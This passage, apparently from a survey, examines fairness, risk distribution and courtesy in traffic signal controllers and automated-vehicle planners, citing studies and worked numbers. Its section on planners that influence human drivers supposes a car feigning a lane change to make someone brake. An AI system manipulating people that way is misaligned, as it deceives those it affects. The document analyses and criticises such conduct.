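Compared with plan B, plan A saves one vehicle-hour in every hour of traffic. But someone who leaves home by the side road on 220 working days a year spends 11 hours a year waiting at the junction under plan A, compared with about two and a half under plan B. A main-road commuter saves 37 minutes a year under plan A. An $\alpha$ of about 0.18 is enough to change the choice from A to B, so a designer who gives long waits a little extra weight will reject plan A.

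Minimizing the Gini coefficient selects plan C, although everyone waits longer than in plan B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it is a good reason not to use an inequality index without an efficiency term. The worst-off rule also has a weakness, because it would rank a wait of 39 seconds for everyone above plan B, adding 19 seconds for each of 1,200 drivers to save one second for each of 60. An α-fair objective would give the same result only if $\alpha$ were about 120.

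### A fairness term in a learned controller

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, tried to prevent starvation, where a small stream of traffic waits very long because serving it lowers the total score. They simulated a real road network in Colorado Springs with 18 junctions. Their controller replaces the traffic signals. Within 30 metres of a junction, each automated vehicle repeatedly chooses to stop or go, and the human drivers behind it have to follow its lead. Elsewhere, every vehicle follows the Intelligent Driver Model. The reward for each decision is

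$$r=r_{\text{own}}-0.2\,\sigma_q^2-0.5\,T-c$$

The first term depends on how long the vehicle's own queue has been waiting. It is positive when the vehicle goes and negative when it stops. The second term is the queue parity penalty, where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the queue lengths on the eight approaches.

$T$ is a conflict signal that lowers the score only if the vehicle goes. It is the number of vehicles about to enter the junction on conflicting paths, divided by five and capped at 1. Two such vehicles therefore take 0.2 off the score. The controller also receives $T$ as an input, so it can hold back before a conflict develops. The term $c$ is 1 if a built-in safety rule overrules a decision to go, and 0 otherwise.

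Like the learned ramp meter's reward described earlier, the parity penalty depends on queue lengths rather than waits, and here this can favour the wrong plan. The average number of cars in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. In plan A above, about 3.3 cars are waiting on the main road and 3 on the side road, while in plan B the numbers are 6.7 and 0.7. A penalty on unequal queues would therefore favour plan A, in which side-road drivers wait three minutes. The penalty is also small, at most 0.05 if the scaled queue lengths run from 0 to 1, while the conflict penalty can reach 0.5. The own-queue term may do more to prevent starvation because it includes waiting time.

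A second layer of the system sends automated vehicles to parts of the network that have too few of them. A coordinator predicts the share of automated vehicles on each road and makes roads with a shortage count as shorter when the vehicles plan their routes. For example, if the target share is 55% and the predicted share is 25%, a 500-metre road counts as 350 metres. A vehicle may switch to a new route up to 20% longer than its original one, and its passengers bear the extra travel.

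Islam and Li tested shares of automated vehicles from 40% to 90% and ran each setup ten times. They compared their controller with ordinary signals and with an earlier learned controller by Wang and colleagues.

| Controller | Automated vehicles | Mean wait | Maximum starvation | 99th percentile of waits | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 0% | 7.09 s | 500 s | 135 s | – |
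| Wang and colleagues | 40% | 6.42 s | 437 s | 151 s | 16.5% |
| Islam and Li | 40% | 5.69 s | 243 s | 107 s | 15.7% |
| Islam and Li, with routing | 40% | 5.85 s | 281 s | 126 s | 20.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 90% | about 5.5 s | 375 s | 128 s | 20.6% |
| Islam and Li | 90% | 3.71 s | 140 s | 61 s | 2.9% |
| Islam and Li, with routing | 90% | 3.34 s | 70 s | 48 s | 2.6% |

The headline results are reductions of up to 53% in mean wait, 86% in maximum starvation and 86% in conflicts, but they are measured against different baselines. The first two compare the full system, with 90% of vehicles automated, to traffic signals with no automated vehicles. The third compares the controller without routing to Wang and colleagues' controller, also at 90% automation. At 40% automation, the controller without routing cut mean wait by 20% and maximum starvation by 52% compared with signals, but cut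 conflicts by only 5% compared with Wang and colleagues' controller.

Maximum starvation is the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on some approach stays above 60 seconds. Islam and Li measured for 500 seconds, and the signals had the worst possible score, with one approach blocked the whole time even though the mean wait was only seven seconds. These signals were probably badly timed, and the 86% might be much smaller in a comparison with well-timed ones. The conflict rate is the share of decisions to go that the safety rule overrules. It is not a crash rate, and it leaves out human drivers' decisions.

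The fairness term seems to have done little harm to efficiency. Without routing, mean waits were shorter than with the earlier controller at every share tested, and fuel use was at most about 1% higher. But fairness might still lengthen the mean wait compared with an optimal controller. No controller with additional goals could beat one that minimised the mean wait, so the earlier controller must have been some way from the optimum. Islam and Li also introduced the parity penalty and the conflict signal together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

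When only 40% of vehicles were automated, routing raised throughput at the junctions by 9% but also lengthened waits and increased conflicts. Islam and Li explain that sending scarce automated vehicles to one junction takes them away from another. They estimate that routing becomes worthwhile somewhere between 50% and 60% automation.

### Waits of human drivers and automated vehicles

A controller that minimises total delay may also learn to favour automated vehicles, because they react faster and waste less green time. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, trained a signal controller with a penalty for this:

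$$F=\frac{|\bar d_{\text{human}}-\bar d_{\text{automated}}|}{\max(\bar d_{\text{human}},\,\bar d_{\text{automated}})}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average delay of each type of vehicle. If human drivers wait 30 seconds and automated vehicles 20, $F$ is 0.33. Making the automated vehicles wait 30 seconds too would reduce $F$ to 0 without helping anyone, so the cost function also includes average delay and safety. $F$ also doesn't reflect a starved side road. If 40% of the vehicles on each road are automated, $F$ is 0 under plan A because both types have the same average delay.

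In Sekar and Nezamoddini's simulation of one four-way junction, the controller cut average delay by 24.1% compared with traditional methods, and a "fairness ratio" between the two types improved to 1.59. Since $F$ never exceeds 1, this ratio must be a different measure, probably one type's average delay divided by the other's. If so, one type still waited 59% longer on average.

### How a lane position shifts danger

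Automated vehicles distribute risk among road users mostly through ordinary driving, rather than through choices about whom to hit. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Moving towards the truck makes the cyclist safer but puts the car's passengers in more danger, and moving towards the cyclist does the reverse. The paper cites a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car could choose its position in the lane to minimise its own exposure to risk.

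The lighter party in a collision usually suffers more, because its speed changes more. If $A$ and $B$ collide at a relative speed $v_{\text{rel}}$, the change in $A$'s speed is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their masses. When a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes 94% of the change in speed. When the same car collides with a 15,000 kg truck, the car takes 91%.

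The same formula applies to following gaps. Suppose a 2,400 kg automated vehicle follows a 1,200 kg car too closely and hits it at a relative speed of 6 m/s. The collision changes the speed of the car in front by 4 m/s and that of the automated vehicle by only 2 m/s. A shorter gap may save the automated vehicle's passengers a little time, but most of the extra danger falls on the people in front.

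A questionnaire in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes an automated vehicle behind a cyclist, with a passenger who wants to get to the office on time. If the vehicle stays behind, the passenger may be late. If it overtakes within its lane, it passes too close to the cyclist to be safe. If it uses the opposite lane, it breaks a road rule.

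The table gives made-up numbers for the choice between the cyclist and the truck. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. The cyclist would suffer a harm of 0.8 in a collision with the car, and the car's passenger would suffer 0.3 in a collision with the truck. For simplicity, the example ignores other injuries. All figures in the table are per million passes.

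| Lane position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with truck | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average risk | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.15 | 3.7 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Near the truck | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.7 |

When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, protecting only its passenger means driving closer to the cyclist. Driving in the middle results in the fewest collisions and the lowest average risk, while driving closer to the truck distributes the risk most equally.

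### A planner that weighs everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this choice explicitly. At each step it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path. A neural network predicts where other people will go, which gives the probability of a collision. The estimate of harm comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to US data on serious injuries:

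$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

$\Delta v$ is the change in speed from the formula above, $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. There are separate versions for people in vehicles and for unprotected people, such as cyclists. Both leave out age and gender by design.

The planner first applies a maximum acceptable risk. It rejects any path above this limit unless every path exceeds it. For example, overtaking a group of cyclists might be too risky when staying behind them is not. Among the remaining paths, the planner minimises a total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. The risk part combines four principles:

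$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- Lowest overall risk, $J_B$, is the average risk of all road users.
- Equal risk, $J_E$, is the average difference between the risks of each pair of road users.
- Protection of the worst-off, $J_M$, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1.
- Responsibility, $J_R$, reduces the weight on people who create danger themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles also carry a small share of responsibility because of their vehicles' mass.

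In the lane example, the middle position is best under $J_B$, and the position near the truck is best under $J_E$. All positions are equally good under $J_M$, because the cyclist could suffer a harm of 0.8 in any of them.

The researchers compared this planner with a selfish one, which considers only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The four weights were equal, but the responsibility principle had no effect because the simulated road users didn't react to the automated vehicle.

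Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The automated vehicle faced about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the automated vehicle because a collision harms them more.

This is partly to be expected, since the ethical planner minimises the same estimates that the comparison uses. Harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent check, and on that measure the advantage was weaker. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

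### Objections to the principles

Geisslinger and colleagues had shown a year earlier that the principles can fail badly when used alone. Suppose a vehicle must choose between two paths. On the first, two people will certainly die. On the second, one person has a 1% chance of a trivial injury and the other is safe. A vehicle following only the equality principle would take the first path, because both people face the same risk there.

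Protecting the worst-off has a different absurd consequence. On a scale where the greatest possible harm is 1, it would mean accepting a harm of 0.99, with certainty, for one person and any number of others to spare that person a 1% chance of a harm of 1.

Minimising overall risk avoids both results but permits a large risk to one person if that slightly reduces the total. This is the usual objection to utilitarianism, which judges an action by its total benefit. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others, but accepted programming that reduces the number of victims if nobody can tell in advance who they will be. Under that distinction, choosing a lane position by average risk might be acceptable, but choosing a victim in an unavoidable crash would not.

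The responsibility principle depends on facts that a car can't observe, such as whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or running from an attacker. The formula as printed also has a problem, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users to get $J_B$ but doesn't do the same for $J_R$. With ten road users, a person who is 30% responsible would have a weight of 0.1 − 0.3, so endangering that person would lower the cost. The researchers say they wanted to rule this out, so the missing division is probably a misprint.

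For the maximum acceptable risk, the difficulty is choosing the number. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose one and say that society should decide.

When the principles are combined with equal weights and $\gamma=1$, the total cost rejects both the two certain deaths and the certain harm of 0.99. But equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. In ordinary driving, risks may be a few in a million, while the greatest possible harm can be close to 1. If slowing down slightly reduces that harm from 0.80 to 0.79, $J_M$ falls by 0.01, which counts as much as removing a 1-in-100 risk from every road user. The exponent $\gamma$ is meant to correct for the fact that $J_M$ ignores probability, but it would have to be about 62 to shrink a harm of 0.8 to one in a million.

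The planner also drew a published critique, Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the debate over whether the planner takes some principles out of context and whether those principles can directly oppose each other. The lane example shows such a conflict, since average risk and equality favour different positions. The outcome then depends on the weights, which none of the planner's principles determine.

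### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates collision probabilities only from the automated vehicle's point of view. When the automated vehicle overtakes a slower car through the driver's blind spot and cuts in, the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because the vehicle can track the other car precisely, but the other driver doesn't know that it is coming.

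Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each encounter: the risk to the automated vehicle, given its uncertainty about the other road user, and the risk to the other road user, given that person's uncertainty about the automated vehicle. The planner minimises only the first risk in its egoistic setting, only the second in its altruistic setting, and the average of the two in its collective setting.

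The tests of these settings covered 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a US freeway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the automated vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how well other people can predict the automated vehicle.

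The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the automated vehicle at much greater risk but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective setting did. This is evidence against ignoring the passengers' risk altogether.

The effect on progress was small and depended on the road. At T-junctions, where the collective planner tended to let another vehicle pass before turning, it covered about 1% less distance on average than the egoistic one. At merges it covered up to 2% more when other drivers could predict its movements well, because it then used narrower gaps.

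These percentages are changes in estimated risk, not in injuries. The researchers set other people's uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the automated vehicle did. On a real road, a planner would have to estimate what a driver has noticed, and an error could make the vehicle merge assertively in front of someone who hasn't seen it.

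### What people would accept

Passengers might reject a car that exposes them to extra danger for the sake of others. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people approved of cars that would save the most lives but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them no matter what. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked instead about ordinary driving.

Their survey, based on a representative sample in Germany, showed participants an automated car between two other road users. They could move the car sideways in 99 steps. They learned that a crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the middle position made it least likely. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part.

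On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a crash more likely. They did almost the same when they imagined themselves as passengers in the automated car. Changing the split from equal numbers to five people against one shifted the car's position by about eight or nine steps. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but with one person on each side the difference could easily be due to chance.

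People seem more willing to accept a small extra risk than certain death for the sake of others. But participants faced no consequences when they moved a car on a screen, and they might choose differently when buying one. Excluding more than half of the original sample also makes the result less representative. Current cars couldn't follow the preference reliably either, because, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out, they lack data on how many people are in another vehicle.

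### Competing views of a fair share

An argument for equal waits is that everyone has the same claim to a public road, so drivers on a quiet street should not wait longer just because there are few of them. However, equal waits at each junction don't produce equal delays over whole journeys, and they don't reflect how urgent each trip is. A maximum wait, like the four-minute limit on Minnesota's ramps, may be a better way to respect the same claim, because it protects people from extreme delays without making everyone else wait just to equalize waits.

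Dietrich and Weisswange (2019), in *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Beyond Hazard Scenarios*, propose that an automated vehicle should choose its behaviour so that every road user has a just share of the possible manoeuvres. They applied this idea on a partially automated prototype and compared it with an advanced but egoistic system. Their criterion covers cases that waiting time and crash risk do not capture well, such as a car that leaves another driver no room to change lanes.

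*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that designers should distribute risk fairly as well as minimize deaths and injuries. Fair could mean equal. Similarly, an expert group of the European Commission wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected almost as well as other road users. But a planner could equalize risk by endangering its passengers more without making anyone else safer, so equality should count only when it reduces somebody's risk.

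A stronger view gives priority to vulnerable people. Heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road, so it seems fair for their occupants to bear more of the risk than cyclists and pedestrians do. Krügel and Uhl mention this as a possible justification for giving cyclists extra room. The poor results of Tolksdorf and colleagues' altruistic setting suggest that the priority still needs a limit.

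Another position is to choose the lowest total and compensate those who lose. This can work for delay. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, plan A costs each side-road driver 78 cents compared with plan B. The main-road drivers could cover this by paying about 4 cents each and still gain, since the ten seconds they save are worth 5.6 cents. The argument is much weaker if nobody pays the compensation, and an average value of time may be far too low for an urgent trip.

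Compensation is harder to defend for risk than for waiting time. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing crash risk in money, but Geisslinger and colleagues say that using a monetary value of life to weigh injury against property damage would violate human dignity under the German ethics code. Geisslinger and colleagues also describe Contissa and colleagues' proposal for an "ethical knob", which would let a car's user choose a setting between altruist and egoist, with a higher insurance premium for more selfish settings. The premium could help pay for injuries after a crash, but a cyclist beside the car would face the extra danger without having agreed to it.

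## How human drivers respond to courteous and assertive vehicles

How much weight an automated vehicle gives to other people's outcomes affects how those people drive. Drivers who find that driverless taxis always make room may start cutting in front of them. If a controller trains among simulated drivers that never adapt in this way, its training score will overstate how well it does on the road.

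During an encounter, human drivers brake or press on depending on what the other vehicle does. Over weeks or months, they also learn what to expect from a whole class of vehicles. The Intelligent Driver Model captures a little of the immediate response, since its driver brakes when a car pulls in ahead, but none of the longer-term learning.

Recordings from real roads suggest that people treat automated vehicles differently. In an earlier analysis of Waymo's road data, Wen, Zheng and colleagues found that people followed a Waymo car at shorter time gaps and with steadier speeds than they followed an ordinary car. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, they used the recordings to build two models of the driver behind, one for following a Waymo car and one for following an ordinary car. When the simulation did not capture the change in people's behaviour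 accurately, the controller could perform worse than it should have.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about someone else's outcome relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to driving. A driver with orientation $\varphi$ tries to maximise

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi)\,r_2$$

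where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward and $r_2$ is the other driver's. At $\varphi=0$ only the driver's own reward counts. At 45° both count equally, which Schwarting and colleagues call prosocial, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gives something up to make the other worse off.

For example, suppose a car on a motorway can slow down to let another car merge. If it does, it loses 2 seconds and the merging car saves 6. Slowing down scores $-2\cos\varphi$ and carrying on scores $-6\sin\varphi$, so the car makes room if $\tan\varphi$ is greater than 2/6, or $\varphi$ is above about 18°. At 45° it makes room whenever the other driver saves more time than it loses. At 90° it makes room even if it loses a minute and the other driver saves only a second.

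The formula covers only two drivers. If making room also delays ten cars behind by a second each, the total delay is 12 seconds, to save 6. A car at 45° would still make room unless $r_2$ included those ten delays.

The social weight $\beta$ in Psarou and colleagues' routing reward is equivalent to $\tan\varphi$, the weight on other people that remains after dividing the formula by $\cos\varphi$. Their most successful setting in Ingolstadt, 0.1, corresponds to an angle of only 6°. At 0.5, or 27°, human drivers did better still, but the automated vehicles and traffic as a whole did worse. The best angle in an experiment therefore depends partly on what the algorithm is able to learn, so it doesn't establish how considerate a vehicle ought to be.

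Schwarting and colleagues tested whether the angle $\varphi$ helps predict the paths people drive. They took 92 merges from recordings of US Highway 101 and learned the reward functions from human driving. Their program tries several values of $\varphi$ for each driver, predicts a path for each value, and favours the value whose path best matches what the driver just did. It assumes all drivers respond to one another.

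| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline, other cars treated as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all selfish | 0.95 |
| Best single angle for each driver | 0.82 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

The headline improvement is 25%, of which about 5 points come from modelling the interaction and the rest from the angle. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. But in the merge described in detail, the second driver looks selfish at first, turns prosocial after a few seconds to let the other car in, and then looks selfish again. An orientation that changes twice in one merge probably describes the manoeuvre more than the person. The recordings also test only the predictions, and the automated car's own merging and turning were simulated.

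*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction (2023)* raises a more basic problem. Some outcomes, such as avoiding a collision, benefit both drivers, so it is unclear whether the formula should count them as a driver's own benefit or the other driver's.

### How a merge changes with the angle

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) avoids that difficulty by giving a crash a fixed penalty of −20, whatever the angle. The rest of the reward uses the formula. The merging car's own share rewards speed and penalises arriving faster than the car ahead. The other drivers' share, which counts only the cars directly ahead and behind, rewards choosing a large gap and entering near its centre, and penalises arriving slower than the car behind.

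Poots trained controllers at different angles and tested each on 100 simulated merges in medium traffic. The other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and a quarter of those in the lane next to the ramp didn't cooperate.

| Result of 100 merges | 0° (selfish) | 45° (prosocial) | 90° (altruistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody brakes hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Under 10 s to collision with the car ahead | 0 | 3 | 9 |
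| Under 10 s to collision with the car behind | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor position in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average merging speed | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

(Poots's text attributes the three short times at 45° to the car behind instead of the car ahead.)

The selfish car tends to pull in front of faster traffic, while the altruistic one tends to come up too fast behind the car ahead. In four of the altruistic car's seven hard-braking incidents, the merging car itself braked. Being considerate to the driver behind also means merging faster here, so a courteous car is not necessarily slow or hesitant. With only 100 merges per setting, chance could explain much of the difference between two incidents and seven, but the differences in position are too large for that.

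*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) also found that an intermediate angle worked best, here for vehicles already on the highway. Four automated vehicles and 20 simulated human drivers shared the road while another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. The reward had separate weights for human drivers ("sympathy") and other automated vehicles ("cooperation"). When the automated vehicles were selfish or cooperated only with each other, most merges by a human driver failed.

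| Altruistic vehicles | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The two percentages in each row are close because the simulated vehicles can't stop and wait, so one that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the ramp. The researchers also designed the scene so that no automated vehicle could make room alone. They set the human drivers' time gap to half a second, half of what Wu and colleagues used on their ring road, so at 25 m/s these drivers leave less than 14 metres to the vehicle ahead. The simulated drivers hardly ever slow down for a merging car, although real drivers sometimes do. The results show that altruism can solve a problem that requires several vehicles to help, but not how common such problems are.

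A bonus for a successful merge also has about ten times the effect of the other terms in the altruistic reward, so altruism in this experiment mostly means helping that one merge succeed. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle that makes room slows everyone behind it, but they found that both human-driven and automated vehicles covered more distance on average than when the automated ones were selfish. Some of that gain probably came from preventing crashes that real drivers would have avoided by waiting.

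### Whether better traffic requires altruism

Peng, Keskin and colleagues (2021), in *Connected autonomous vehicles for improving mixed traffic efficiency in unsignalized intersections*, gave two automated vehicles a reward with almost nothing in it for their own trips. Each leads a line of simulated human drivers round a closed loop, and the two lines cross at a junction without signals. The reward is

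$$r=-10\,|v_0-3|-n_{\text{slow}}-0.1\,\lVert v\rVert$$

where $v_0$ is the first vehicle's speed in m/s, $n_{\text{slow}}$ is the number of vehicles slower than 1.1 m/s, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is a measure of the speeds of all the vehicles together. The first vehicle learned to keep a steady speed, and the second learned to time its arrival so that the two lines didn't meet. Far fewer vehicles stopped than with one automated vehicle or none.

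The last term penalises speed, even though the reward is meant to promote efficiency. Peng and colleagues added it because the second vehicle otherwise tended to accelerate as hard as it could to get its line out of the way, instead of slowing down to let the other line go first. The target speed is only 11 km/h, so fewer stops may not mean shorter journeys. The human drivers again follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and no vehicle turns or changes lanes.

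Vehicles may not need an altruistic reward if helping others also helps them. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits (2025)* reports that self-interested vehicles, trained with a simple reward, reached what it calls collective rationality, in which individual choices produce an outcome that is efficient for everyone. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* tested five courtesy strategies and found that courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, its egoistic strategy gave better and fairer traffic flow than its altruistic one at the same level of courtesy, but was less safe.

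Human drivers lost time in Psarou and colleagues' routing experiment, so self-interest did not benefit everyone there. The outcome probably depends on whether a selfish choice also slows the car that makes it. A car that blocks a merge in dense traffic may soon have to brake for the disturbance it caused, while one that takes a busy street through town delays other people and is gone before the effects spread.

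### Influencing the other driver

An automated vehicle can also plan around the effect it will have on people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues proposed a planner of this kind in *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions* (2016). It assumes that the human driver will choose the best response to whatever the car does, and it picks the action with the best result after that response:

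$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\;R_R\big(x,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current situation, $u_R$ the car's actions, $R_R$ its reward, and $u_H^*$ the human response that the car predicts. The car pulls in front of a driver when it is rewarded for slowing them down, and backs up a little when it is rewarded for getting them to cross a junction first. The planner selects backing up, which nobody programmed as a signal, because the modelled human is more likely to go when the car is further back.

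The planner treats the car as the leader and the human driver as the follower. Partly to remove this one-sided control, Schwarting and colleagues used a model in which each side keeps adjusting to the other. Treating the car as the leader is also risky if the model of the driver is wrong. If it predicts that drivers will brake whenever the car pulls in front of them, the car will pull in front of a driver who is looking at a phone and may not brake.

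All driving influences other drivers, so influence alone doesn't make a manoeuvre manipulative. A reasonable test is whether the manoeuvre accurately shows the other person what the car is about to do. A car that backs up to let someone cross passes this test, as does one that edges towards a gap because it intends to merge. A car that pretends to change lanes to make somebody brake would fail, even if total travel time fell.

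Even honest influence can be unfair. Toghi and colleagues describe two automated vehicles that get into formation to slow down one human driver so that another can cross to an exit. The formation deceives nobody, but the slowed driver has no say in it and may not know it is deliberate. If the first driver loses two seconds and the second avoids missing the exit, most people would probably accept this as ordinary courtesy on someone else's behalf. It would be harder to accept if the vehicles did it every day in the same lane, or for their operator's own taxis. A reward that adds up everyone's time does not distinguish between these cases.

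### Taking advantage of a vehicle that yields

A simple calculation shows why people might exploit polite vehicles. Suppose that a driver who cuts in saves 5 seconds if the other vehicle makes room, and loses 20 seconds if it doesn't and the driver has to drop back. Cutting in then saves time on average only if the other vehicle makes room more than 80% of the time. The driver therefore has a reason to cut in front of an automated vehicle that always yields, but not in front of a human driver who yields seven times in ten.

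This could undo the benefits of courtesy. In the merging example above, making room saved a net 4 seconds. If drivers learn that the vehicle makes room and, for each one who gains 6 seconds, two others cut in to gain 1 second each, the net saving falls to 2 seconds. With enough such drivers, it becomes a loss. A vehicle at 45° that knew how much each driver would gain would refuse the extra requests, because each delays it by 2 seconds to save the other driver 1, but in practice it can't see how much a driver stands to gain.

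*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* makes a similar argument about people on foot, who may step out in front of automated vehicles because they expect the vehicles to avoid conflict. According to the paper, they do this only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of breaking social rules. Those drawbacks depend on whether other people break the rules, whether bystanders expect conformity, and whether an authority enforces the rules. Many drivers who could push in at the front of a queue don't, so people won't necessarily exploit automated vehicles just because it would save time.

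The evidence from real roads is mixed. Waymo's recordings show that people keep shorter gaps behind its cars, which is consistent with the argument. However, Wen and colleagues also cite field experiments in which people felt more comfortable behind an automated vehicle than behind a human driver. Drivers may follow closely because the car is smooth and predictable, and following closely isn't the same as cutting in. In the Interstate 24 simulations described earlier, simulated drivers did move into the gaps that automated cars left, but they followed a fixed rule and would have done the same with any car.

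Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of California crashes involving automated vehicles, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57% of cases. They argue that many of these crashes happened because the vehicle did something unexpected. If so, those drivers had not learned to predict the vehicles, let alone exploit them. The 57% figure would be more informative if compared with the share for human-driven cars on the same streets. Better evidence would come from counting how often people cut in ahead of automated and ordinary cars at the same merges, and checking whether the difference grows over the months after a service opens.

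Making a vehicle more assertive can only partly solve the problem. The vehicle can stop offering gaps, but its safety rules still require it to brake when somebody forces a way in. People who understand this can exploit those rules whatever value of $\varphi$ the designer chooses. Assertiveness mainly deters drivers who wait to see whether the vehicle will let them in.

### One policy with many driving styles

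Poots, and Toghi and colleagues, trained separate controllers for different angles. Reward-conditioned training instead produces one controller for many settings. The network takes the weights of the reward function as an extra input and learns to drive under many combinations of them. After training, somebody can change its driving style by changing that input. Kumar and colleagues' adjustable time gap, described at the start, works on a similar principle.

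Wen and colleagues' controller takes four such weights:

$$R=\omega_1R_{\text{gap, own}}+\omega_2R_{\text{gap, behind}}+\omega_3R_{\text{smooth, own}}+\omega_4R_{\text{smooth, behind}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The gap terms reward matching the speed of the vehicle in front and keeping a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The smoothness terms penalise strong or sudden acceleration. Two of the four terms concern the human driver behind, so increasing $\omega_2$ and $\omega_4$ makes the car more considerate without retraining.

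An expert compares pairs of drives, and the program adjusts the weights until the preferred drives tend to score higher. In simulation, the controller improved safety, efficiency and smoothness for both vehicles. But the expert decides what is good for the driver behind, so a driver who likes to follow one second behind would count as badly served, even though that driver might disagree.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used reward conditioning on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained one policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, using it to control all the vehicles in traffic, with varied rewards. This partly answers the objection to fixed drivers, because every driver in the simulation learns. A cautious vehicle meets aggressive ones that have learned to take advantage of it. But these drivers learn from a reward function that the researchers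 wrote, and whether people would learn the same habits is an open question.

When driving style is adjustable, companies can easily sell assertiveness as a feature. In October 2025 Tesla added a "Mad Max" setting to its supervised driving software, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the other settings. Reuters reported that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had contacted Tesla for more information. The agency also said that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic law. In driverless taxis, the operator chooses the driving style. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its taxis more assertive after finding that overly passive driving caused disruption in busy cities.

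Waymo has some reason to consider the traffic around its cars, because a blocked street delays its other taxis. A private owner who picks a faster driving style saves time, but much of the inconvenience falls on the drivers who have to brake for the extra lane changes. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* warns that drivers can annoy or mislead others by being too conservative or too aggressive, and that researchers still lack basic knowledge of how two road users respond to each other from moment to moment. A company or regulator therefore cannot easily know in advance how assertive a setting can safely be.

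### Language models that bargain over the road

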